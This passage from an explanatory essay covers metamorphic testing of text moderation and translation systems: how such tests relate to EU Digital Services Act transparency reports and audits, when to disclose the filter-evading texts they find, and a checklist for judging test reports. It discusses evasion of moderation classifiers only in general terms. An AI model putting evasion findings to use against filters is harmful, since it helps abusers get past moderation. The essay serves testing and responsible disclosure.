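Many of the reports are also incomplete. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest did neither.

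A metamorphic test wouldn't meet this reporting duty by itself. A violation rate isn't accuracy, precision or recall, and it can't replace the labels needed to calculate them. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, from the research project DSA Observatory, similarly argues that people have to judge an automated system's decisions, because counting what the system did can't reveal its mistakes.

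The tests could still support other parts of a report. The template has a free-text field for error indicators such as the miss rate, and providers are asked to describe, where possible, how errors vary between groups. A company could include the results of a group substitution test there if it explained the method. The Act also requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, and regulators may ask those platforms to explain how they test their algorithms. A set of metamorphic tests, with the failures and the reviewers' judgements, would be useful evidence for the audits and the explanations.

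Another field in the template comes closer to measuring harm. In it, providers must report a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of all views that went to content that breaks the law or the platform's rules. Where applicable, they must also estimate how many views such content gets before they act on it. A metamorphic test produces neither figure, but a platform could combine the test with these figures by checking how many views its disguised posts had received.

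These duties apply to the platforms. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers' right to data under the Act doesn't extend to Jigsaw, although Google owns it. A company that only supplies a moderation model may therefore never have to publish its error rates, so its customers have to ask for them.

### Publishing the failures

If a report gives only percentages, readers can't tell whether the altered texts kept their meaning, and developers can't reproduce the faults. Publication can also lead to repairs. Bing had fixed about a third of the errors that Ji and colleagues reported by the time they submitted their paper.

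There is little reason to withhold translation test data, except for private text and a few cases kept hidden for later tests. Few people would gain from knowing, for example, that Google mistranslates "prisoners of privilege".

With text moderation, publishing a list of disguised insults that get past a filter also shows people how to evade it. Keeping the list secret gives limited protection, since anyone can post a message and see whether it appears. MTTM's disguises came from real messages, so evaders already knew all the general methods. The list still saves them the work of searching, and it could help people who would otherwise never have tried.

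Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective a working counterexample to the fear that transparency helps people evade moderation, because Jigsaw published more about its training data, thresholds and performance than its competitors did. That supports publishing documentation, but it is weaker evidence for publishing exact texts that currently defeat a filter.

Testers can publish the metamorphic relations, the failure rates, the number of cases and examples with harmless words, as the MTTM paper does with "Hel1o". They should give the exact failures to the provider first and set a deadline for releasing at least some of them publicly. Without a deadline, a provider could keep a serious fault secret indefinitely. Testers can usually publish wrongful flags in full immediately, because a harmless post that was blocked doesn't help anyone evade the filter.

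The Digital Services Act has a similar compromise for researchers who request data from a very large platform. The platform may ask the regulator to change the request if access would create significant security vulnerabilities, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. Testers could handle failing cases the same way, by giving other researchers the full set under conditions and publishing a summary.

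### A checklist for judging a test report

1. Which system did the testers run, on what date, and with which version, settings and threshold? For a language model, does the report include the prompt and any policy?
2. Did they test the complete service, including text normalisation, word lists and human review, or only the classifier?
3. Where did the source inputs come from, and do they resemble the text and languages that the reader's own users write?
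4. How many source inputs did the system get wrong before any alteration?
5. Does the relation hold for this task, and did people check the altered inputs before seeing the system's output?
6. Does the test include edits that should change the output?
7. Did the testers rerun unaltered inputs to find out how much the output varies anyway?
8. How many violations did people read, did they choose them at random, and what did they count as a real failure?
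9. Did anyone also read a sample of the passes and measure wrongful flags?
10. Does the report give the number of cases and an interval for each kind of alteration, or only the worst rate or an overall average?
11. If it compares systems, did they all receive the same inputs at about the same time?
12. Had the developers already seen the test cases or trained the system on them?
13. If the report claims resistance to evasion, how many attempts did the testers make, and could they see the results of earlier ones?
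14. If it gives a failure rate for real users, which figures come from the test and which are assumptions?
15. For each serious failure, who would notice it, and what could happen before they did?
16. Has the provider changed the system since the test, and can anyone still run the test again?
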